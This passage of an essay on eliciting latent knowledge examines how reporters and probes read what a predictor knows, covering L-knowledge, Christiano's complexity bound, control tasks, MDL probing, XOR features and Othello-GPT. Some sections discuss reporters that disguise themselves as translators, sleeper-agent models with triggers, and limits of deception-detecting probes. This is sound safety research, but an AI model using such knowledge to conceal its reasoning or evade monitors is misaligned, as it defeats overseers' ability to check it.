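A program could also have the right key built in. That adds 128 bits to its length, but it has to try only one key, which takes 2¹² steps. Its total is 628 + 12 = 640, the same as before. Demski's formula gives the same total whether a program has the key or searches for it, although the book was supposed to illustrate the difference between the two.

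One alternative is to charge for time in direct proportion, for example one unit for every million steps.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | *K* + log *T* | *K* + *T*/10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1,000 | 2³⁰ | 1,030 | about 2,074 |
| Decryption by trying every key | 500 | 2¹⁴⁰ | 640 | about 10³⁶ |
| Decryption with the key built in | 628 | 2¹² | 640 | about 628 |

A limit of 2,500 on the linear score allows the translator and excludes the brute-force search. It still allows the program with the key built in, even though the predictor may never have had the key. Counting running time linearly also brings back the problem with computation penalties, because a translator for a larger predictor has more to read. If the translator needed 10¹¹ steps, its linear score would rise to 101,000, well over the limit, while its logarithmic score would rise only to about 1,037.

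Lu and Oliveira describe another measure, which counts only a program's length but requires the program to finish within a fixed time. If that limit were the predictor's own running time, a predictor that runs for 10¹² steps would leave enough time for a translator that needs 10¹¹ steps, but far too little to try every key. This measure seems closer to Demski's idea of a computationally close version of the predictor. In the case of the encrypted book, the answer depends on the exact formula, although a later post that builds on L-knowledge treats the formula as unimportant so long as its value increases with both length and time.

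None of these limits separates conclusions the predictor has stored from those a short, fast program could derive. A very short program can combine "the key is in box 3" with "box 3 is on the truck", so a predictor that never combined them would still count as knowing that the key is on the truck. The limits exclude only inferences that take a lot of computation or a long program.

The later post suggests a change that would help with this. It would penalize the reporter only for what it does beyond retrieving facts the predictor already holds. "The key is on the truck" would carry no penalty if the predictor had stored it, and a small one if the reporter had to join the two facts. The penalty would then measure the reporter's own inference. But someone would first have to establish which facts the predictor had stored, and that depends on what kinds of reader count as merely retrieving a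 fact.

### Christiano's bound

Christiano replied to Demski that the computation a translator needs may have no fixed limit, but that the problem could still be tractable. For example, a translator might always be 0.1% as complex as its predictor. It would then grow without limit as predictors grew, but training both together would be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone. Demski had assumed that the Alignment Research Center was already measuring the translator relative to the predictor, and asked why that ratio couldn't also be arbitrarily large.

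Christiano's answer depends on a stricter definition of knowledge than Demski's, the one from the 2021 report, in which the predictor has to use a fact to get a lower loss. It doesn't have to be aware that it is doing so. Under that definition, Christiano saw some hope for a bound of this form:

complexity of the translator ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor in use + a term for the human's model

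In the later post's reconstruction of the argument, the reporter could, in the worst case, rebuild the predictor from scratch, which would give it everything the predictor knows. It would then need only a model of how people think, so that it could answer in their terms, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor.

In the 2021 report, though, Christiano and colleagues described the worst cases as those where the translation is more complex than the predictor. The bound still allows this if the term for the human's model is large. If complexity means length of description, a predictor that simulates simple physical laws might take 10,000 bits to describe, and a model of human concepts a billion. The translator could then be about 100,000 times as complex as the predictor and stay within the bound. The bound rules out a translator whose complexity keeps growing while the part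 of the predictor in use and the human's model stay the same.

The later post objects that the bound covers only what the predictor explicitly represents. The predictor might represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are without representing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter would then have to calculate that, and other questions could need much longer calculations. Any single question can be broken into smaller ones until the predictor's stored facts answer them all, and adding up the work gives an upper limit for that question. But there is always a harder question, so the post concludes that a bounded reporter can be honest about only a limited set of questions.

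The vault example is a rather weak objection, because comparing a location with walls takes little computation and the human's model already includes the concept of being inside something. The objection is stronger for questions that require a long chain of reasoning that neither the predictor nor a person has done. On Christiano's definition, the predictor doesn't know the answers to these questions, so an honest reporter may leave them out. The bound is plausible for this narrow version of the problem, but it doesn't extend to a reporter that has to answer everything people might ask.

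A screen placed in front of the camera is the clearest example of how much the narrow version leaves out. As the later post points out, what happens behind the screen may no longer affect the footage. The predictor can then stop tracking the diamond without losing accuracy, and by Christiano's definition it doesn't know whether the diamond is still there. It still has to represent the screen, because the screen determines what the camera shows. John Wentworth, quoted in *ELK Thought Dump*, proposed concentrating on whether there is a screen in front of the camera. A reporter that answered that question honestly could warn people about the plan even if nobody had worked out where the diamond was.

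### When a reporter knows too much

Demski didn't consider it a problem that these definitions might credit the predictor with knowledge it doesn't have. The danger is that the predictor knows something people don't. If a reporter reveals everything in a larger category that includes all of the predictor's knowledge, people will learn at least as much as a direct translator would have told them. Sometimes they will also learn a truth that the predictor hadn't worked out.

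The argument requires the larger category to include everything the predictor knows, and Demski had doubts about whether L-knowledge does. L-knowledge requires a program that is right whenever it answers, so one that is right 95% of the time doesn't qualify. A predictor could therefore act on a very good guess without having L-knowledge of it. Demski suggested that one could relax the requirement but didn't develop the idea.

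Demski was also concerned about knowledge that a system uses for planning. In one example, the vault launches itself into space with the diamond inside, while the sensors show nothing unusual. Demski conjectured that if a system's plans depend on a fact, so that it would act differently if the fact were different, then it has L-knowledge of that fact for a fairly low *L*. A proof of this conjecture would provide reassurance about plans like the one in the example.

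The reporter's additional answers also have to be true. L-knowledge guarantees this by definition, since it admits only programs that are never wrong when they answer, but training a reporter doesn't. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons for itself instead of looking at the predictor. If such a reporter learned from questions that people could answer, its abilities won't extend to harder ones. It could give correct extra answers throughout training, then confident wrong ones about a plan that no person understood.

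A generous budget also leaves room for reporters that conceal how they work. Some contest entrants had hoped to identify a human simulator by adapting it to predict other human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that any reporter has a more complicated version that is hard to adapt this way. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, even the disguised simulator will be simpler and faster than the translator. Using invented numbers again, a simulator that used 300 and a disguise that added 100 would fit easily within the budget of just over 1,030 that the translator needed. Demski's claim that extra knowledge is harmless therefore holds for true answers, but it doesn't justify giving a reporter a larger budget during training.

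Even true answers can mislead someone who wants to know why a system acted as it did. Demski distinguishes a vault that uses hidden knowledge to carry out a harmful plan from one that detects a burglar tampering with the sensors and does nothing because its reward isn't affected. L-knowledge is a reasonable standard for the second vault, which is negligent, because it identifies facts the system could easily have taken into account. But if a reporter deduces a camera flaw from the vault's records, that supports only the complaint that the vault should have warned its owners, not the claim that it had noticed the flaw.

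## Part-of-speech probes and the case for linear readers

Demski and the Alignment Research Center set limits for reporters that nobody had built. Researchers studying language models had already faced a smaller version of this problem in experiments where the reporters were probes and the questions were about grammar. They argued over it from about 2019 to 2022, and the dispute produced several controls that researchers still use and much of the case for keeping probes linear.

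A part-of-speech probe reads the activations at one word and labels the word as a noun, a verb or some other class. These probes score very well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether such scores show that the language model has learned grammar or that the probe has. The activations at a word usually reveal which word it is, so a probe trained on nearly a million labelled words can memorise that "the" is a determiner and "quickly" an adverb. In that case the training labels supply the knowledge of grammar, and the probe uses the activations only to recognise the word.

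### Random labels

To measure how much a probe could memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task that the language model couldn't have learned. They took the 45 tags of a standard collection of annotated English text and drew one at random for each distinct word. The word kept that tag in every sentence, so "run" might always count as a conjunction. Nothing about grammar or meaning predicts these tags. The probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

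selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The part-of-speech probes took their input from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Some were linear, and others were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
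|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags and more than twenty points on the random ones. This shows that they could have memorised the real tags, though it doesn't prove that they did. Even the linear probe could memorise a great deal. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, switches off a random part of it at each training step. It hardly helped, and it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layers to ten units worked much better.

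The probe with a hidden layer also often labeled "Systems" as plural in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the annotators had tagged it as a singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining one sign that the word was a name with another that it was plural. If so, the probe inferred the wrong answer from two accurate readings. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

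On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the closest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the simpler probe can't extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure, and they allowed that a larger probe may be the better choice for this task. A limited reader can therefore miss information that the predictor has computed.

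### The case for the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers shouldn't limit probes at all. On their view, a probe is a tool for estimating mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about the tag *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before reading the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading them. Nobody can measure the second term directly, but a probe's average loss gives an upper bound on it. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits, and a probe reading the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A better probe brings this estimate closer to the true value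 from below, so limiting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computing something from data can't add information about anything else. A language model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. Pimentel and colleagues called Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy, because by this measure there is no difference between a representation that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned to work them out.

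This is the most demanding of Demski's three levels of knowledge, where anyone who knows how the dominoes stand also knows how they will fall. Pimentel and colleagues are right that mutual information can't separate the predictor's work from the reader's. But that seems to me a reason to measure something else, since we need that separation to find out what the predictor worked out.

Their own experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as these lists, because one can work out the word from the activations. Yet in six of the eleven languages they tested, the probes did no better with BERT, and in Turkish they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. The probes had failed to extract information that was in BERT's activations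 with the training data they had. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how easily a reader can extract information, and left that to others.

They also objected to the control task. The best way to solve it is to look each word up in a table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though learning a language involves plenty of memorising. They preferred to keep the real tags and change what the probe reads, for example by replacing the activations with fastText's word vectors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed this disagreement by finding that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

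Another problem is that control-task accuracy reflects both the probe and the network it reads. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared the language model GPT-2 with a copy whose weights had been reset at random. On the control task's random tags, a linear probe scored 48.75% with the trained network and 35.76% with the reset one. A probe with hidden layers scored 69.58% and 45.71%. Training had apparently made it easier to recognise words from the activations.

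Li and colleagues also tried using GPT-2 as its own reader. They trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the sentence, to make the model output the tag. The prefix had the lowest selectivity of their readers, at 19.80 points compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. But on the reset network, it got 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe still got 38.84%. The selectivity result suggests that the prefix itself contributes more to the tagging than any of the other readers, while the reset-network result suggests that it contributes the least.

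### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered one way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe, send Bob its weights, and then send whatever corrections he needs where the probe is unsure or wrong. The total length of the message is

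*L* = *L*(*θ*) − Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

*L*(*θ*) is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights *θ*. The sum covers every word, and *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the probe gives the correct tag *yᵢ* after reading the activations *xᵢ*. A probe that memorises can make the second part short, but its weights take many bits to send.

The main method uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. In the second, Alice sends a small batch of tags instead of the weights. She and the receiver train the same probe on that batch, and she uses the probe to encode the next, larger batch in fewer bits. The message is short if the probe learns from few examples. The two methods gave similar results.

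Voita and Titov applied a probe with two hidden layers to ELMo, the kind of probe Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Layer 0 contains ELMo's representation of each word before the model uses the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
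| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Sending the tags with no probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 1, the probe's accuracy on the real and random tags differed by less than six points, but the random tags required a message more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags but still needed a longer message for them. The training method also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's later layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

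Replacing ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, while keeping the real tags, produced a weaker contrast. In a second set of part-of-speech data, the message grew only from 209 to 273 kilobits. Much of a word's grammar follows from the word and its neighbours, and even a random network preserves information about them.

The formula has the same form as the Alignment Research Center's loss, *A* + *λR*, with the errors as *A* and the size of the probe as *R*. Measuring both in bits fixes *λ*, which the Center had to choose by hand. It also makes the penalty matter less as the data grows. With ten times as many words, a probe that saves a little on each word can use roughly ten times as many bits of weights before the penalty outweighs the savings. Unlike Demski's *K* + log *T*, the formula doesn't penalize running time, so a short program that reasons for a long time would look like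 an excellent reader.

### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. They start by choosing a class of readers, *V*, such as all linear probes. The usable information that *X* carries about *Y* is then

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any reader in the class can reach when it sees *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest without seeing *X*. If the class includes every possible function, the difference between the two becomes ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. For a smaller class, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. For readers that understand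 English but can't break codes, it carries almost no usable information until someone decrypts it.

This measure handles Demski's encrypted book better than the formula for L-knowledge, provided the class of readers excludes programs that try every key. It also gives partial credit for good guesses, which L-knowledge doesn't. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the best reader in the class is right 95% of the time and has 95% confidence in each answer. About 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry about 0.71 bits of usable information out of a possible 1.

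Someone still has to choose the class, so the limit can be called arbitrary, as before. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept this and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, so that using linear probes tests whether the encoding is linear. They decline to say which class is correct. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same approach to comparing representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information in total while little of it is usable.

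Hewitt and colleagues also measured what the activations add to the information in the word alone. They trained one probe on the word's layer-0 representation together with the activations, and another on the layer-0 representation with zeros in place of the activations, then compared their performance. When they had instead compared a probe on the activations alone with one on the layer-0 representation, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits about a coarse set of tags and its second layer only 0.16. With the new method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss of grammar in the second layer was therefore a loss of word identity, a cause Hewitt and Liang had suspected in 2019.

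### What a linear probe can infer

All these measures favour small or simple probes, and a linear probe is about as simple as a reader can be, but it can still perform inference. In the depot log, let *a* be 1 if the key is in box 3 and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if box 3 is on the truck and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predictor stores both facts in its activations and never combines them. A linear probe can still work out whether the key is on the truck by giving *a* and *b* a weight of 1 each and answering yes if their sum is above 1.5.

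| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Above 1.5 (*a* and *b*) | Exactly one of *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

The probe outputs yes only when the key is on the truck, so it has inferred something that the predictor never inferred. Ordinary training on correctly labelled logs would find suitable weights, and none of the controls would detect the probe's inference. The probe needs only two weights and a threshold, so its description is very short, and the conclusion counts as fully usable by linear readers. A control task wouldn't detect the inference either, because it tests whether the probe can memorise, and this probe hasn't memorised anything.

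The same trick works with more facts. With twenty stored facts, a linear probe can test whether all of them are true by using a threshold of 19.5, or whether more than half are by using 10.5. It can also add up weak clues, such as stored details of a conversation that hint at the user's gender.

The argument requires activations that store each fact as one of two well-separated values. A commenter on Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) pointed out that it can fail otherwise. Suppose *a* is true when one number between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5, and *b* is true when a second number does. The pairs (0.95, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.95) should both give "no" for "*a* and *b*", but their midpoint, (0.675, 0.675), should give "yes". A weighted sum of the two numbers at the midpoint is the average of the sums at the other two pairs, so it can't exceed a threshold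 that neither of them exceeds.

Some conclusions are also impossible for any linear probe to compute, even from clean values. Suppose the key is in either box 3 or box 4, and only one of these boxes is on the truck. Now *a* means that the key is in box 3 rather than box 4, and *b* means that box 3 rather than box 4 is on the truck. The key is on the truck if *a* and *b* are both true or both false. The probe would have to separate these cases from those where exactly one is true (exclusive-or, or XOR).

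No choice of weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* can do this. For the probe to output yes when exactly one fact is true, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be above *t*, so their sum is above 2*t*. For it to output no when neither is true, *t* must be at least 0, so 2*t* is at least *t*. The sum is therefore above *t*, and the probe wrongly outputs yes when both facts are true. Swapping the yes and no outputs doesn't help, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

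A linear probe can succeed if the predictor's activations also contain *c*, which is 1 when *a* and *b* are both true and 0 otherwise. Then *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1 when exactly one fact is true and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that correctly matches the key's box to the truck's box would therefore be evidence that the predictor had combined the two facts in some way. It wouldn't show that the predictor had matched the boxes itself, because the probe might be doing that last step.

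### Unexpected features in language models

This evidence would be more convincing if language models combined facts only when the result was useful. Marks expected this, and set out to refute a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that models also represent combinations with no obvious purpose. Marks trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop of true and false statements about cities, such as "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Half the statements began with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and half contained the word "not".

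Marks trained one probe to detect whether either the speaker was Alice or the statement contained "not", but not both. A language model has no obvious need for this combination, but the probe was almost perfect, as were the probes for every other such combination Marks tried. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the speaker and the "not" separately, but the probe for the combination did no better than 75%, the most a linear probe can reach without an extra feature for the combination. So the feature depended on something the model had learned in training.

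Marks and the commenters proposed several explanations without settling on one. A model might compute many combinations early, before determining which will be useful. Or it might represent "Alice" slightly differently when a "not" is present because the same parts of the network handle both, and a probe could detect the difference. In the second case, the model would have no use for the combination, so by Christiano and colleagues' standard the model wouldn't count as knowing the combination, however accurate the probe was.

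These features could also mislead a probe for truth. A probe trained only on statements without "not" may rely on both "true" and "exactly one of 'true' and 'contains not'", because the two always agree on those statements. They always disagree on statements with "not", so if both signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. If the signal for truth is twice as strong, and the probe weights each signal by its strength, the total falls from 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the probe's answers are still right. Marks found that the combined features seemed to be weaker. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

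The post also warns that a truth probe might pick up what people think is true. A language model trained on human writing may already represent common beliefs, and a linear probe could then behave like a human simulator by reading them. Limiting the probe's computation doesn't prevent this if the predictor has already done the simulation.

### Probes for truth and deception today

ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are now mostly of historical interest, but the controls from that period have lasted. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task baselines, using the simplest probe that works, and repeating experiments with different random seeds and data splits. They also recommend comparing probes with ones trained on random representations, and being careful when only a nonlinear probe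 succeeds, as happened at first with board positions in a model trained on the game Othello. Because a probe can read information the model never uses, they want a causal test as well, such as removing the direction the probe reads and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

They consider probes suitable for finding candidates for closer study and for raising an early alarm, but not for judging whether a model is safe. Their main example of an alarm is a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The detector's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues took pairs of short dialogues in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no".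 They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

*u* = average activations for "yes" − average activations for "no"

The detector's score for a new prompt is the sum of the prompt's activations weighted by *u*. A prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that the detector worked because the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions separate the two kinds of prompt. If so, the detector is a good alarm for these models, but it hasn't necessarily found anything that means "dangerous", and its success doesn't show that the model knew it was about to do something dangerous. One could check this explanation by measuring how often randomly chosen directions do as well.

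Even an accurate probe's flags need checking when deception is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe flags 99% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. It would flag about a hundred honest responses for each deceptive one it caught.

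## Othello-GPT and board positions that first needed a nonlinear probe

Barez and colleagues take their example of a result that at first needed a nonlinear probe from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, then tried to read the board from its activations. The rules determine which board each list of moves produces, so researchers can check all of a probe's outputs.

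In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times, so working out its current colour means following much of the game.

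Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each move with 512 numbers. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move given only as the name of a square, such as F4, and no board or rules included. After training, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on games outside its training data. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games had a higher error rate of 5.17%.

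Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes had learned very little about colour. About 47% of squares were occupied on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares.

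The hidden layer may have made such a large difference because the network stores colours in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read, or because the probe works out the colours itself. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, described the extreme case, in which a powerful probe extracts the list of moves and computes the board from it. This is a reasonable worry, since the moves determine the board and a short program can derive one from the other.

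Results from the untrained network are some evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves on its own. Even random weights preserve information about the moves, yet adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped there. But training can make the moves easier to recover, as it did for word identity in GPT-2. The trained network might also have partly computed the board, with the probe doing the rest. Comparing error rates couldn't exclude either possibility.

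### Editing the board

Li and colleagues answered the worry by changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. The procedure went as follows:

1. Run the network on the first part of a game and record its predictions for the next move.
2. Pick one square, for instance E6 with a white disc on it, and suppose that the disc is black. Work out which moves would be legal on this altered board.
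3. Take the activations at the last move in layer 4, and adjust them in small steps until the probe reads a black disc on E6.
4. Let the network compute the next layer from the edited activations, edit that layer in the same way, and continue to layer 8.
5. Compare the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

Each adjustment in the third step is

*x* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

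Here *x* is the list of activations, *L* is the probe's loss with the altered board as the correct answer, and *α* sets the step size. Ordinary training uses the same kind of formula to change a probe's weights, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations.

The fourth step is necessary because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. Li and colleagues show one case in which the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

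To score an edit, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, predictions after the edits averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced no errors.

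A second set of 1,000 boards could never arise through legal play. With the edit, the model averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without it. These boards are a better test of whether the probe was computing the board from the moves. If it was, a successful edit would have had to make the activations resemble those from a different game, and no legal game produces these boards.

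When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the predicted moves still matched the old one. They suggest that the network had too few layers left to adapt. A change in the probe's output is therefore not enough to show that the network's behaviour will change too.

The successful edits show that the network uses the information the probe reads, but not that it stores the fact "E6 is black" in that form. Gradient descent will change whatever moves the probe's answer, including simpler facts from which the probe derives the colour. Nanda distrusted the method because such a powerful technique can push a network far from its normal operation. Nanda also reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of the researchers behind Othello-GPT, had expected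 a truly nonlinear representation.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Olah's prediction was right. Nanda noticed a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, but only on alternate moves. On the other moves, it detected the same pattern with the colours swapped. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions for telling black from white were almost exact opposites.

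Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "theirs" for the opponent's discs. A linear probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white reached at most about 75%, and the best nonlinear probe reached 98.7%.

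To see why the labels matter so much, let *s* be +1 if the disc on E6 is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Turn | *t* | Disc on E6 | *s* | *s* + *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | 2 | black |
| Black | +1 | theirs | −1 | 0 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | 0 | white |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | −2 | black |

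A probe that reads only *s* gets no information about colour, because black discs have *s* = +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half. Adding *t* doesn't help a linear probe. The sum *s* + *t* is 2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so no single threshold separates the colours. The colour depends on whether *s* and *t* match, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

Two hidden units can solve it. One outputs *s* + *t* when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −(*s* + *t*). Their outputs sum to 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

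Empty squares don't need this adjustment, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues identified them linearly with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, as soon as the network had gathered information from the earlier moves. This explains how the linear probes of 2022 did fairly well overall while getting so many colours wrong.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at every layer, without gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

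### Translating and inferring

By the strict definition, "E6 is black" was a derived conclusion, because the network apparently stores whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probe combined the two. But the network had already done the difficult part by tracking every flip in the game, so the probe only had to turn "mine" into "black". Christiano and colleagues would expect even an honest translator to do that much computation.

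A probe's form of computation doesn't reveal whether it is only translating what the predictor already represents. In the depot example with two boxes, a probe that checks whether the key's box is the one on the truck also computes an exclusive-or, and it may reach a conclusion that the predictor never drew. A computation penalty would treat this probe and the Othello probe alike. The evidence that the Othello probe only translates came from studying the network. Researchers found the form in which the network stores the board and showed that editing it changes the network's moves.

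The new labels still require an exclusive-or. Someone preparing them has to combine each disc's colour with whose turn it is, and anyone who wants to know whether a disc is black or white has to reverse that step after reading the probe. The total amount of inference is about the same, but it has moved from the probe's weights into a rule that a person can state in one sentence and check, which seems a real improvement.

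The result also counts against insisting on linear probes. In 2022, someone who accepted only linear probes would have compared their error rate of 20.4% with 26.7% for an untrained network, and might well have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracked the colours. In fact it tracked them almost perfectly, but the linear probes classified them in different terms from those the model used. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

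They also doubt that there is always a neutral choice of terms. Suppose a network calculates gravitational force and has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. In Othello, the better labels are obvious in hindsight because the game is symmetrical between the players. If nobody shares a predictor's concepts, a failed linear probe would leave people unsure whether the predictor lacked the knowledge or they had probed for it in the wrong terms.

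### How far the board model goes

A linear probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear representations of the board in Othello networks of several sizes, including one with a single layer. Editing the one-layer network's board representation didn't change its moves as expected, while editing a four-layer network's worked about as well as in the original Othello-GPT. By the checklist of Christiano and colleagues, the one-layer network satisfies the correlation condition but apparently not the use condition, so it doesn't know the board in the intended sense.

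Even the full-sized network may not always rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This order differs from the usual account, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board in this half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for no edit. This suggests that the network has more than one way to find a legal move.

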